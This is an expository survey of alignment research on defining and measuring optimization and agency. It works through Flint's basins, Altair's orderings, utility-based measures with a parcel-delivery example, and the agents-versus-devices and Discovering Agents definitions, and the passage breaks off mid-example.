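The condition that excludes the bottle cap also excludes some very capable systems. One commenter imagined an advanced AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which stops caring once someone disturbs it. Its target set is the same as its basin, because it does nothing to restore the position. So by Flint's definition it is not an optimizing system, even if it locks the doors and reinforces the building against earthquakes.

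Flint could reply that the configurations should include the surroundings. If a hand reaches for the board and the AI guarding it pushes the hand away, the system has moved from a state with a hand near the board to one without. The basin now contains both states, so it is larger than the target set. The AI then fits the definition, but the same reasoning supports counting the cap, since rain that lands on a capped bottle runs off and no longer threatens the water. The AI can handle a far wider range of threats than the cap, but this is a difference of degree.

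Ngo described a goal that has no target set. If someone wants to travel as fast as possible, there is no state in which they have succeeded, because they will always try to go faster. We could name 1,000 kilometres an hour as the target, but the traveller wouldn't slow down on reaching it. Flint had made much the same point about a bank balance.

Ngo thought the problem went deeper, because Flint hadn't defined what it means to "evolve towards" a target set. If a system must reach the target, one that gets closer every day but never arrives doesn't qualify as an optimizing system. If getting closer is enough, the definition needs a way to tell which of two configurations is closer, which amounts to ranking all of them. Separating target configurations from the others then adds little. Ngo suggested using a utility function instead of a target set and keeping Flint's requirement about disturbances.

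### Attractors and agents

Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote the most critical review of Flint's essay, doubted that the definition was new. She called it the standard mathematical concept of an attractor, and mathematicians routinely study attractors that involve only some of a system's dimensions. She also considered it redundant to require that a system keep converging despite disturbances, because a system that remains in its basin after a disturbance still converges by definition. This is right about a single disturbance, but a system under continual disturbance may stay in its basin and never get near the target.

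Since the definition wasn't new, Kosoy thought its value had to come from its applications, and she found two of these poorly justified. Her main objection was that the definition omits learning. She summarized agency as optimization plus learning. An agent can steer a class of possible universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A ball rolls to the bottom of its valley, but it can't find out which valley it is in and act accordingly.

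Kosoy argued that if the definition of optimization did not require learning, any discussion of "optimization risks" would have to cover pandemics, since bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, which optimizes for higher temperatures. It would also have to cover a particle accelerator accident that creates an expanding bubble of altered vacuum. These dangers need very different solutions. She also preferred a utility function to a target set, because it allows outcomes to be better or worse by degrees.

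Flint placed optimizing systems between AI services in general and goal-directed agents. Kosoy asked for an example of an AI system in that middle group and complained that Flint had offered only trees, which are not AI. Barnett's lunar lander may be an example, since it corrects its course but learns nothing during the flight. Kosoy's broader point still matters to engineers, because a controller that can learn about an unfamiliar city can cause trouble in many more situations than the lander can.

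### States that move up an ordering

Alex Altair, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, replaced the target set with an ordering of states in his introduction to the subject, posted as an unfinished *Draft* in 2023. There, optimization occurs when a system's state moves up the ordering over time. Any two states must be comparable, but they can be equally good. Altair avoided the name "preference ordering" because it suggests that an agent has the preference in mind, which he considered only a special case.

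He gave two examples on an imaginary planet covered in fog. In the first, probes that land there keep ending up in clusters because they roll down into hidden craters. The ordering ranks states higher when the probes are lower down. In the second, a rocket brings samples back to Earth. The ordering puts states with the samples safely on Earth at the top and nearly all other states tied at the bottom.

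A state doesn't rank higher just because it will lead to a better one. Samples in the rocket on its launch pad rank no higher than samples that blew up after launch. The probe therefore rises in its ordering throughout its descent into the crater, while the rocket makes no progress until it gets home. Flint's test works better on the rocket, since someone could push it off course halfway through the flight and watch it correct itself.

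Altair measured the *absolute optimization* of a state using Yudkowsky's number of bits, and defined *relative optimization* as the difference between the absolute optimization of two states. For example, suppose the outcomes of three fair coin flips are ranked by number of heads. Three heads has 3 bits of absolute optimization, because only one outcome in eight ranks that high. Two heads has 1 bit, because half of all outcomes have at least two heads. Going from two heads to three is therefore 2 bits of relative optimization. Relative optimization is zero if a system stays in the same state and negative if it moves to a lower-ranked one. Altair suspected that relative optimization would be the more useful measure, much as voltage matters only as a difference between two points.

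The subtraction reduces the bottle cap's score from ten bits to a relative optimization of zero, because when the cap keeps all ten portions of water in the bottle, the state starts and ends at 10 bits. Someone who finds eight portions left and tops up the bottle raises the state from about 4.2 bits to 10, a gain of 5.8.

The AI that guards the chess set also scores zero, because a perfect guard never improves the position. We could give it credit by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the AI, though Altair warned that a measure must handle such comparisons with great care. But the same comparison would again give the bottle cap ten bits.

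An ordering handles the traveller who wants to go ever faster, because it doesn't need a top. It also gives the right answer about the one-pass solver. If we rank the numbers the register can hold by the height of the curve at each one, the solver moves the register to the top of the ranking in one step. But the program that writes zero also does well if we rank numbers by how close they are to zero. The *Draft* accepts any ordering as an input, though Altair believed that in nearly all practical cases there is one that the system more or less objectively optimizes for.

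A reader suspected that a solar flare would count as an optimization process under these criteria. Altair agreed that it probably would, as a ball rolling into a basin does. He expected the really dangerous AI systems to be agents, but wanted to understand optimization in general before moving on to that narrower class. This is also a reply to Kosoy, who wanted to begin with agents. Altair then raised a worse problem himself. Someone could choose the ordering to fit whatever a system did, as Dovetail's stone illustrates. Altair considered this problem solved and dealt with it in another draft.

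Altair also disagreed with Ngo and Kosoy about utility functions. He argued that we need to know how much better one state is than another to choose between uncertain outcomes, but not to measure optimization. Armstrong's example of a gamble with a ten-trillion prize suggests that ignoring this information can cause problems.

### A block in the Game of Life

Simple model worlds make these disputes about counting easier to settle. Altair recommended testing his framework on Conway's Game of Life, and Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar had already applied concepts of optimization to it in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). Each square on the game's grid is either alive or dead. At every step, a live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. All other squares die or stay dead.

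In a two-by-two block of live squares with everything around it dead, each square has three live neighbours, so the block never changes. If someone kills one square, each of the other three still has two live neighbours and survives. The dead square has three, so it comes back to life at the next step.

| Live squares among the four | Number of arrangements | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | The block stays as it is |
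| Three | 4 | The missing square returns in one step |
| Two or fewer | 11 | Every square dies |

The basin of the block therefore contains five of the 16 arrangements, and its target set contains one. If all 16 are equally likely and the ordering ranks states by the number of live squares, a state with three has about 1.7 bits of absolute optimization and the full block has 4. Repairing the block therefore amounts to about 2.3 bits of relative optimization. Unlike a bottle cap, the block can replace a missing quarter of itself, but its basin is narrow. Adding one live square that touches a corner of the block makes the pattern settle permanently into a different five-square shape.

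The Game of Life also avoids the entropy objection. Its rules are not reversible, so five different arrangements can become the same one without leaving any trace of where they started. And because the grid has a definite list of states, nobody can enlarge the basin by adding imaginary switches. Physics has reversible laws and no agreed list of features to count, so both problems return when the definition is applied to a real bottle.

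### Which part does the optimizing

Flint wanted to stop asking which part of a system is the optimizer, but several people tried to use his definition to answer that question. One reader suggested that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the environment into an optimizing system for that task. On this view, the object performs better if the system reaches its target faster and withstands more disturbances, and its intelligence is more general if it can solve more tasks and more varied ones. This comes closer to what Kosoy wanted, because it covers many environments. It also excludes the ordinary bottle cap, since adding one to a bottle doesn't make spilled water return.

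Dovetail's page *Optimizer* proposes a related test for systems whose states have locations. If two states differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to an optimizing trajectory, that is good evidence that the optimization comes from that region. The page adds that, under most definitions, a system can undergo optimization without any particular thing doing it. Dovetail's page *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering, and applies robustness and retargetability only to systems that contain an optimizer. A ball in a valley therefore has neither, whereas Flint considers it slightly robust.

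Filan's liver example is a problem for both tests, as it was for the counterfactual definition. Scrambling a person's liver would end their earnings, so by Dovetail's test the liver is responsible for their rising bank balance. The other test has the same problem, because adding a liver to someone who lacks one turns the person and the economy into a system that optimizes for money.

Retargetability offers one way to handle the liver case. A small change to someone's brain might make them pursue fame instead of money, while changes to their liver affect their health without giving them a new ambition. But retargeting doesn't always identify a single part either. A commenter pointed out that someone can make a thermostat keep a room warmer by turning up the dial or by tampering with the sensor so that it reads too low. Unlike changes to sensors, changes to the parts that act on the world usually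 can't retarget a system.

Another possibility is to identify the optimizer as the fragile part of the system, since Flint observed that a robot can cope with many changes to a vase but few to its own code. One reader considered this a useful rule of thumb but not a definition. A well-built AI should keep working after one of its servers goes down or part of a hard drive is corrupted, so the most capable optimizers might not look fragile at all.

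Wentworth discussed the relation between an optimizer and its target in *Optimization at a Distance* (2022). A week later he posted *Bits of Optimization Can Only Be Lost Over A Distance*, whose title states a limit on that relation. Suppose a gardener has eight valves, two for each of four fields. If she always opens valve 5, her choice is worth 3 bits compared with opening one at random. A random valve would have watered the same field one time in four, so the result there is worth only 2 bits. No arrangement of pipes could make the result worth more than 3 bits, because where the water goes depends only on which valve she opens.

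This limits how much an optimizer can achieve far away, but having a distant effect doesn't by itself make something an optimizer. Requiring a distant target would exclude the bottle cap, because the cap touches the water it holds in. A dam that keeps a town dry 50 kilometres downstream would still qualify, even though, like the cap, it can't respond if someone drills a hole in it.

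## Attempts to measure optimization with a utility function, 2021 to 2024

Altair's ordering, like Yudkowsky's bits, records which of two outcomes is better but not how much better. Extra bits can therefore add very little value, as a comment on *How to measure optimisation power* shows. If every solution to a problem is worth between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99, one bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99. Another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

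A ranking also can't determine which gamble to choose, as Armstrong's ten-trillion prize example shows, but a utility function can. Several alignment researchers tried to use a utility function to measure optimization, and the first obstacle was that utilities have no natural unit.

### Utilities without units

Suppose a customer assigns a utility of 0 to a lost parcel, 3 to a late one and 4 to one that arrives on time. These numbers describe the gambles she would accept. She is indifferent between a guaranteed late delivery and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of on-time delivery and a 25 per cent chance of loss, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function.

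Their theorem doesn't fix the numbers completely. If we multiply the customer's utilities by ten and add 100, they become 100, 130 and 140, and she makes exactly the same choices. For her, a late delivery really is three quarters of the way from loss to punctual delivery, but the "3" is a convention, like the number of degrees in a temperature. A measure of optimization should therefore stay the same when we multiply all the utilities by a positive number or add the same amount to each.

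Yudkowsky's measure passes this test easily because it ignores everything except the order. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, began by restating it in a more general form. They assume a *default distribution*, the probabilities of the various outcomes if the system doesn't act. The optimization power of an outcome *x* is then

−log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as *x*).

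The original method of counting outcomes is the special case where all outcomes are equally likely by default. The *expected optimization power* of an action is the average of this number over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

If the customer's parcels normally go by a courier who loses a third of them, delivers a third late and a third on time, a lost parcel scores 0 bits, a late one log₂(3/2) (about 0.58) and a punctual one log₂ 3 (about 1.58). The engineer is considering two robots. Robot A always delivers late, while robot B delivers half of its parcels on time and loses the rest. Robot A's expected score is 0.58 bits and robot B's is 0.79, so the measure ranks robot B higher. The customer prefers robot A, which gives her an average utility of 3, compared with 2 for robot B. Even the courier, who averages 2.33, is better for her than robot B. If a late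 delivery were worth 1 to her instead of 3, she would prefer robot B, but neither robot's score would change.

### Measuring from the worst outcome

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's first repair replaced shares of probability with shares of utility. The new measure calculates what fraction of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. A fraction like this changes when someone shifts all the utilities, so they measured each utility from that of the worst possible outcome. In symbols, with *p* for default probability, *u* for utility and *w* for the worst outcome, the score of *x* is

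−log₂ [ sum of *p*(*y*) × (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*w*)) over every *y* at least as good as *x* ÷ the same sum over all outcomes ].

In the parcel example, a late delivery contributes 1/3 × 3 = 1 to the total and a punctual one contributes 1/3 × 4, or about 1.33. Punctual deliveries contribute four sevenths of the total, so a punctual delivery scores about 0.81 bits. The only outcome worse than "late" contributes zero by construction, so outcomes at least as good as "late" contribute all the utility, and a late delivery scores zero bits.

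The authors wanted utilities partly because of a case with three outcomes. They thought getting the second best should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst, but their formula gives it 0 bits in both cases. The formula also still ranks robot B, at 0.40 bits, above robot A, at 0.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel abandoned the repair for another reason, its sensitivity to outcomes that never happen. Suppose someone adds a fourth outcome, in which the robot burns down the city, with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero. They argued that a sufficiently terrible invented outcome can push the score as low as you like, because nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding it. The formula doesn't quite support this. Measured from −1,000, the three real outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, so their shares of utility almost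 match their shares of probability. The score for a punctual delivery rises from 0.81 bits to 1.58, and the score for a late one from 0 to 0.58. The new measure therefore gives almost the same results as the old one, and the customer's preferences again make hardly any difference except through their order. The repair still fails, because a score that depends on an outcome with no chance of happening is a poor measure of a delivery.

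A commenter suggested measuring utility from the status quo instead of the worst case, so that someone who turns 1,000 dollars into a million gets more credit than someone who had a million all along. MacDermott replied that if the status quo means the default average, the formula divides by zero, because gains and losses around an average cancel out. Other reference points would bring back the same kind of sensitivity.

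### Wentworth's description lengths

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) had already connected utilities with bits in another way. An efficient code gives short strings to common things. Morse code, for instance, uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". The best code for a probabilistic model of the world describes an outcome of probability *P* in log₂(1/*P*) bits.

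Wentworth defined optimizing a system as reducing the average number of bits needed to describe it in the code of a fixed model. This means changing the world to fit the model, the reverse of the usual process. For example, suppose the model says there is probably a house on the site where Flint's building crew is working. A pile of timber then has a long description and a finished house a short one, so the crew shortens the description by building.

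Any utility function on a finite set of outcomes yields such a model. For the parcels, we raise 2 to the power of each utility, which gives 1, 8 and 16, and divide by their total of 25. The model's probabilities are 0.04 for lost, 0.32 for late and 0.64 for on time, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Each additional unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit. The average description length is 1.64 bits for robot A's parcels, 2.64 for robot B's and 2.31 for the courier's, so the order now matches the customer's.

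Wentworth also showed that the average description length is the entropy plus the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and the divergence is the number of extra bits needed to describe them in a code designed for a different distribution. Robot A is perfectly predictable, so its entropy is zero and its divergence from the customer's model is 1.64 bits. Robot B happens to have the same divergence, so its extra bit is all entropy. On this view, an optimizer makes the world more predictable and more like the model.

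The extra bits one action saves over another are just its extra expected utility under another name, so they depend on the unit of utility. If the customer's utilities are 0, 30 and 40 instead of 0, 3 and 4, she makes the same choices, but robot A saves 6.7 bits compared with the courier instead of 0.67. Wentworth pointed out that every positive multiple of a utility function gives another valid model. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that his equivalence is as strong as it could be, and is therefore useless for measuring how much optimization has occurred.

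A commenter on their post thought the scale might mean something after all. Real systems probably don't always take the best option but are more likely to choose better ones, and the scale of their utilities could then reflect how strongly they favor better options. Another commenter asked where that number would come from. It could perhaps be estimated from how often a system makes small mistakes, but that would require already knowing the system's goal.

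Readers of Wentworth's own post raised other problems. One imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states, of which he dislikes a random quarter and likes the rest equally. Reaching a state he likes narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to about 99.58, however much he cares. Wentworth considered this a virtue, since a large target is easy to hit. The reader then described ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten pigeonholes. Filling the bottom row and filling the top row narrow the possibilities equally, but lifting the rocks to the top takes much more work. Wentworth answered that energy is scarce and useful elsewhere, so the calculation should include the rest of the world. This is reasonable, but it means that measuring the optimization of a wall requires a model of everything else the energy could have been used for.

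Another reader asked about someone who always wants more paperclips. Such a person has no best state, but a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth responded by capping the number of paperclips and letting the cap grow. The length of every description then grows without limit, but the difference in length between any two stays finite, and only these differences affect choices.

Wentworth suspected that Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who describes perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors, had already said all this, and MacDermott confirmed it in a comment. One of the two terms in Friston's formula for evaluating a plan is the same quantity, and Friston often builds his preferred distribution from a utility function in the same way.

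### Six requirements and what they leave

In an August 2023 follow-up, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed what a utility-based measure should do. The measure takes the default distribution, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function, and returns a number.

| Requirement | What it means | Do expected bits meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Tiny changes in probabilities or utilities change the score only a little | No |
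| Invariance under positive scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | Yes |
| Invariance under translation | Adding the same amount to all utilities changes nothing | Yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action no better or worse on average than the default scores zero | No |
| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | No |
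| Convex-linearity | Choosing between two actions by a weighted coin scores the weighted average of their scores | Yes |

The parcel example illustrates all three failures. If the utility of a late delivery rises gradually from 3 to 4, the score of a punctual delivery stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities tie, then drops abruptly to 0.58. The courier, who is the default, scores 0.72 bits despite changing nothing. Robot B outscores robot A. The last requirement in the table comes from information theory, where the entropy of a source is the average information in its individual messages. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel likewise wanted an action's score to be an average over outcomes.

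They added a seventh, informal requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if an imaginary fire can distort it, and interesting if it would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly.

Their main result is that the first six requirements leave only expected utility, with its zero moved and its unit changed. Convex-linearity is the first step in the proof. Every action is a weighted mixture of certain outcomes, so its score must be the average of some number *f*(*x*) attached to each outcome *x*. By strict monotonicity, averages of *f* rank all actions exactly as averages of *u* do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then says that *f* can differ from *u* only by a positive multiple and a constant. Since the default must score zero, the constant is fixed, and the score of any action is

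*a* × (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default),

where *a* is a positive number that may depend on the default and on the utility function. The invariance requirements mean that *a* must shrink by a factor of ten if the utilities grow by a factor of ten.

Only *a* remains to be chosen. One option is to divide by the utility gap between two chosen outcomes. If these are a lost parcel and a punctual one, robot A scores 0.17 and robot B −0.08. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had proposed replacing bits with the number of standard deviations an action gains over the default, which gives 0.39 and −0.20. He also proposed using the share of the possible improvement achieved, which gives 0.40 and −0.20. For a given customer and courier, all these scores rank every possible robot identically, because *a* is the same for every robot. They can differ only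 in comparisons between customers or between couriers.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called this moderately strong evidence that nothing meets all seven requirements, but left open that a cleverly chosen *a* might be useful. "Impossibility" is a slightly strong word for it, because what counts as interesting can't be proved mathematically.

One reader doubted the requirements themselves, giving the example of someone who wants to maximize income and could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity implies that taking it shows more optimization, although the robbery may be harder to pull off. MacDermott replied that it was very reasonable to measure how difficult a result is instead of how desirable it is, but suggested that perhaps we want to credit only useful optimization. Yudkowsky's bits measured difficulty,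 whereas the requirements concern desirability, so it is not surprising that they lead back to utility.

Altair had also tried a measure based on utility in 2012, roughly the rate at which expected utility grows as a fraction of its current size. *What is optimization power, formally?* describes the attempt as promising but inconclusive. The measure fails because adding a constant to every utility changes the result. Robot A improves on the courier by 29 per cent if the utilities are 0, 3 and 4, but by less than 1 per cent if they are 100, 103 and 104. Altair later gave up utilities in favour of orderings.

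### Garrabrant's least disturbance

If no new measure can meet all of the first six requirements, finding one means dropping a requirement. Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops convex-linearity. It requires a way to quantify how much an action disturbs the world, whether the change is good or bad. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good as the one achieved, so any disturbance beyond that does not count.

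In the follow-up, the disturbance is the KL divergence from the default distribution to the new one. Robot A raises the average utility from 2.33 to 3. The smallest divergence that allows this comes from delivering half of the courier's lost parcels on time, so that a sixth are lost, a third are late and half are on time. Robot A's score is this divergence, ⅓ × (log₂ 2 + log₂ 1 + log₂ ⅔), or about 0.14 bits.

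Robot B makes things worse, so it needs a different calculation. Its score is about −0.02 bits, which is minus the smallest disturbance that would restore the default's average utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that the combined measure meets the first five requirements. The parcel example shows how it fails the sixth. If a coin decides each day whether the courier or robot A delivers, the improvement in expected utility is half of robot A's, but the score is 0.03 bits, less than a quarter of robot A's 0.14. As a result, the measure can score an action but not a single outcome. They compared this to having entropy without information, and thought its importance depended on how much one liked that analogy.

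| | Expected utility | Expected bits | Bits from the worst outcome | Description length saved | Least disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (default) | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot A | 3 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Robot B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | −0.33 | −0.02 |

Under Garrabrant's measure, a robot that always delivered on time would score infinitely many bits. Only one distribution is that good, and its code has no string for a lost or late parcel, both of which happen by default. A bottle cap that always kept all ten portions of water in the bottle would also score infinity. Reversing the order in which the divergence compares the two distributions brings the cap back to ten bits and the robot to 1.58. The follow-up allows for other notions of disturbance, so the infinite scores are a fault in one version of the measure, but the choice of notion clearly matters.

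### Tacos, tidy rooms and the default distribution

Every measure in the table needs a default distribution, except Wentworth's, which needs one only to calculate how many bits an action saved. Critics of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* focused on where that distribution comes from.

Garrett Baker, one of its readers, objected that the more we know about how a system works, the less its results surprise us. If optimization is surprise, an optimization algorithm you wrote yourself wouldn't count as one, because you know where it will end up. Altair answered that the measure uses what you would expect if you believed no optimizer was present, not what you actually expect, so learning how the optimizer works doesn't change it. Baker replied that someone who knew everything would still see no optimizers. He compared the definition to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is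 happening" predicts the world. That definition might pick out the right things, he said, but it would be a poor start for atomic theory.

MacDermott replied with the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose he gives a tidy room a default probability of only 1 in 2,048, because he expects it to stay messy without the robot. The robot then scores 11 bits by tidying it. If he learns more about the room and lowers the probability to one in a million, the robot scores about 20 bits. More knowledge of this kind makes the robot look like more of an optimizer, so full knowledge would make its score infinite rather than zero, which is also a problem.

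He also suggested a way to avoid relying on imagined worlds. Someone could set up the messy room, record what happens with the robot, then set the room up again and record what happens without it. This gives the measure an experimental basis for robots, but the experimenter still has to decide what may vary between trials. If she restored every atom and physics were deterministic, the room without the robot would end up the same way every time, so every default probability would be 0 or 1.

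Another reader used the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A sensible measure should give more credit for getting one in the desert, and a default distribution can do this by making tacos rarer there. But she argued that working out how rare they are is nearly the whole problem, because it amounts to knowing which goals are hard to achieve. She was also uneasy that probabilities, which describe someone's beliefs, should determine how much optimization happens in the world.

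Leaving the default out doesn't help. Another commenter imagined a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics either continue to hold or break in one of a vast number of ways. If every outcome counts equally, anything that prefers the laws to hold gets an enormous score when they do, even though nothing unusual has happened. He suggested that people who avoid choosing a default end up with a hidden one.

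Demski has raised a related difficulty, using Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives a visitor to the airport. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but confidently predicts the arrival. The natural default is a friend who turns at random at each junction, but the visitor believes the car will reach the airport whichever way it turns, because the friend knows the way. To construct the default, the visitor has to forget the friend's competence and keep every other belief, which requires already knowing which part of the world is the agent. Demski concluded that the measure works better for checking agents we have found than for finding them.

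The engineer is fairly well placed to measure her delivery robot, since she can leave it in its box and see what happens to the parcels. She can't do the same for a suspected mesa-optimizer inside the robot's network without first working out which weights to remove, and that work would already give her most of the information she wanted from the measure.

Altair also replied to Baker that a measure is not a definition. We can say how much of an object there is by its length, but "a thing that has length" doesn't define an object. Likewise, he defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering, and Yudkowsky's bits only measure how much optimization there is. The taco reader still thought that length belongs to objects in a way that bits don't belong to optimizers.

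The bottle cap creates another problem for the analogy with length. An absent object has zero length, so a measure of optimization should give zero when nothing moves up the ordering. The water in a capped bottle stays where it is, and Altair's relative optimization gives zero, but counting bits against a default without the cap gives ten. Altair's distinction is sound, but it avoids the bottle-cap counterexample only if the measure also compares the state with its own past instead of with a world that lacks the cap.

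### Orderings and gambles

Altair thinks that only choices between gambles require a utility function, so utility functions belong to agents and not to optimization in general. Gradient descent and natural selection don't weigh gambles, and the ordering is enough to tell whether they have moved up. MacDermott wasn't sure the distinction was that clear. He thought it might make sense to put weights on the holes if a ball gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one. But he admitted that it is circular to infer utilities from what a system usually does and then score the system by them.

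*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, examines how well optimizers can be compared using only an ordering of states. Even in a world without chance, identifying the best of several optimizers requires choosing when to compare them. If there is no final moment, an ordering allows only quantiles as summaries, such as the best, worst or median state reached. Judging by the best state favours a system that reaches a peak once and then declines, while judging by the worst favours one that merely avoids decline.

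When outcomes depend on chance, an ordering of the states may not be enough to determine which agent optimizes better. Suppose one agent reaches the best state half of the time and the third best otherwise, while another reaches the second best 99 per cent of the time and the fourth best otherwise. Yudkowsky's bits can rank these agents, but the ranking depends on the reference agent that supplies the default distribution. If four states are equally likely by default, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the defaults are 50, 10, 20 and 20 per cent from best to worst, the first averages 0.66 and the second 0.73. The bits act as a utility function here, but one based on how rare the states are rather than how much anyone wants them. The post argues more generally that adding up expected bits over time turns the problem into ordinary value maximization, and gives this as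 a reason to doubt that the ordinal concept is very useful.

Altair commented on the post that he wouldn't add up anything over time, because once a later state is reached, it no longer matters how good the earlier ones were. In his view, if an agent cares about having had a good journey, its memory of the journey is part of the final state. This deals with the time horizon only for systems that have a final state, and it doesn't address the two gambling agents.

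Dovetail has since accepted part of the criticism. According to its page *Order-theoretic optimization*, an ordering is enough to determine whether a system's trajectory goes up, but comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize typically requires more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function. *Robust Constraint*, a set of unfinished notes, lists other questions that Yudkowsky's measure leaves open, including how far an agent's preferences extend in space and time and whether the system under study contains the agent. If it does, the agent's effects are already part of what one expects to happen, so there is nothing left to measure.

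## Agents defined by compression and by adaptation

Every default distribution depends on a prior decision about which part of the world is the agent. Formal definitions of an agent try to settle that question, so we can read them as answers to Filan, who wanted a criterion based on a system's inner workings. The first came out in May 2018, three months before his post. It took Yudkowsky's informal condition that talk of goals should shorten the description of events and turned it into a probability.

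### Agents and devices

Dennett held that besides taking the intentional stance toward an object, people can take the *physical stance* and predict its behavior from the laws of physics and how it is built. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned these two stances into two kinds of description. A *device* description gives a system's outputs directly as a function of its inputs. An *agent* description gives a goal and predicts the outputs that a mostly rational planner with that goal would choose.

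Let *M*_d be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, assign to the outputs someone has observed, and *M*_g the corresponding probability for the agent descriptions. If a system is equally likely to be either beforehand, then

P(agent | inputs and outputs) = *M*_g ÷ (*M*_g + *M*_d).

If the agent descriptions give the outputs a probability of 1 in 100 and the device descriptions 1 in 900, there is a 90 per cent probability that the system is an agent.

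Orseau and colleagues tried the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which together give 24 possible situations. Under an agent description, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the quickest route, apart from some rate of mistakes. The numbers below are minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so the lower number marks the better description.

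| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92 per cent) |

The agent descriptions make the path to the magenta balloon about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions do. The clumsy path to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because that balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. Both kinds of description fit the random walk poorly, and it counts as a device's only because the device descriptions fit slightly better.

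Orseau and colleagues' definition of an agent doesn't depend on search. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without looking ahead, so Hubinger and colleagues would presumably not call it an optimizer. But under Orseau and colleagues' definition, the intentional stance suits it very well, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. The intentional stance suits a falling stone poorly, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws do.

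The paper puts the thermostat near the boundary between agents and devices because both descriptions of it are about equally simple. The bottle cap is exactly on the boundary. Suppose it can either stay on the neck or come off, and it stays on in ten trials out of ten. The cap has no senses, so a device description is just a fixed rate of coming off. An agent description is the goal of keeping the water in, plus a fixed rate of mistakes. If we average over all possible rates, as the paper does, each kind of description gives the ten results a probability of 1 in 11. The probability that the cap is an agent therefore stays at its starting value of 50 per cent, and a thousand more trials would not change it.

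Drilling holes in some of the bottles does change the result. Suppose the cap's second possible output is sliding down to cover a hole in the side, and we drill the bottle in five of the ten trials. The cap stays on the neck every time, so the device descriptions still assign its behaviour a probability of 1 in 11. But a planner that wanted to keep the water in would have made five mistakes in ten trials, so the agent descriptions assign that behaviour a probability of only 1 in 2,772. The probability that the cap is an agent falls to 0.4 per cent. Filan would presumably accept this verdict, but we reached it by giving the cap an output that no real cap has.

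Orseau and colleagues also leave out Dennett's third option, the *design stance*, which predicts that a thing will do what its makers built it to do. This is the most natural way to think about a cap. Without it, their calculation can treat a cap only as a mechanism or as something that wants the water to stay in.

Filan had objected that anyone with the source code can predict a system without mentioning goals, and a version of his objection applies here. If device descriptions can be any computer program, with shorter programs more probable, they include a general planner with a goal attached. The best device description is therefore at most the planner's length longer than the best agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this limit. But the penalty doesn't count the planning in agent descriptions, so nearly everything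 might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of a goal twice. They accept that the result is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. The engineer would have to choose these settings before she got an answer about her controller.

### Systems that would act differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They argue that the compression test doesn't work for a system with only a few possible behaviours, because the system's description is already too short to compress. They also object that the test considers only what a system actually does,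 so it may mistake the rock for an agent.

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right.

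The experimenter now changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, and lets it learn this over many trials. Going left is now the better choice, and the mouse switches. It also switches if the cheese is usually on the left. Two further changes show what the mouse is after:

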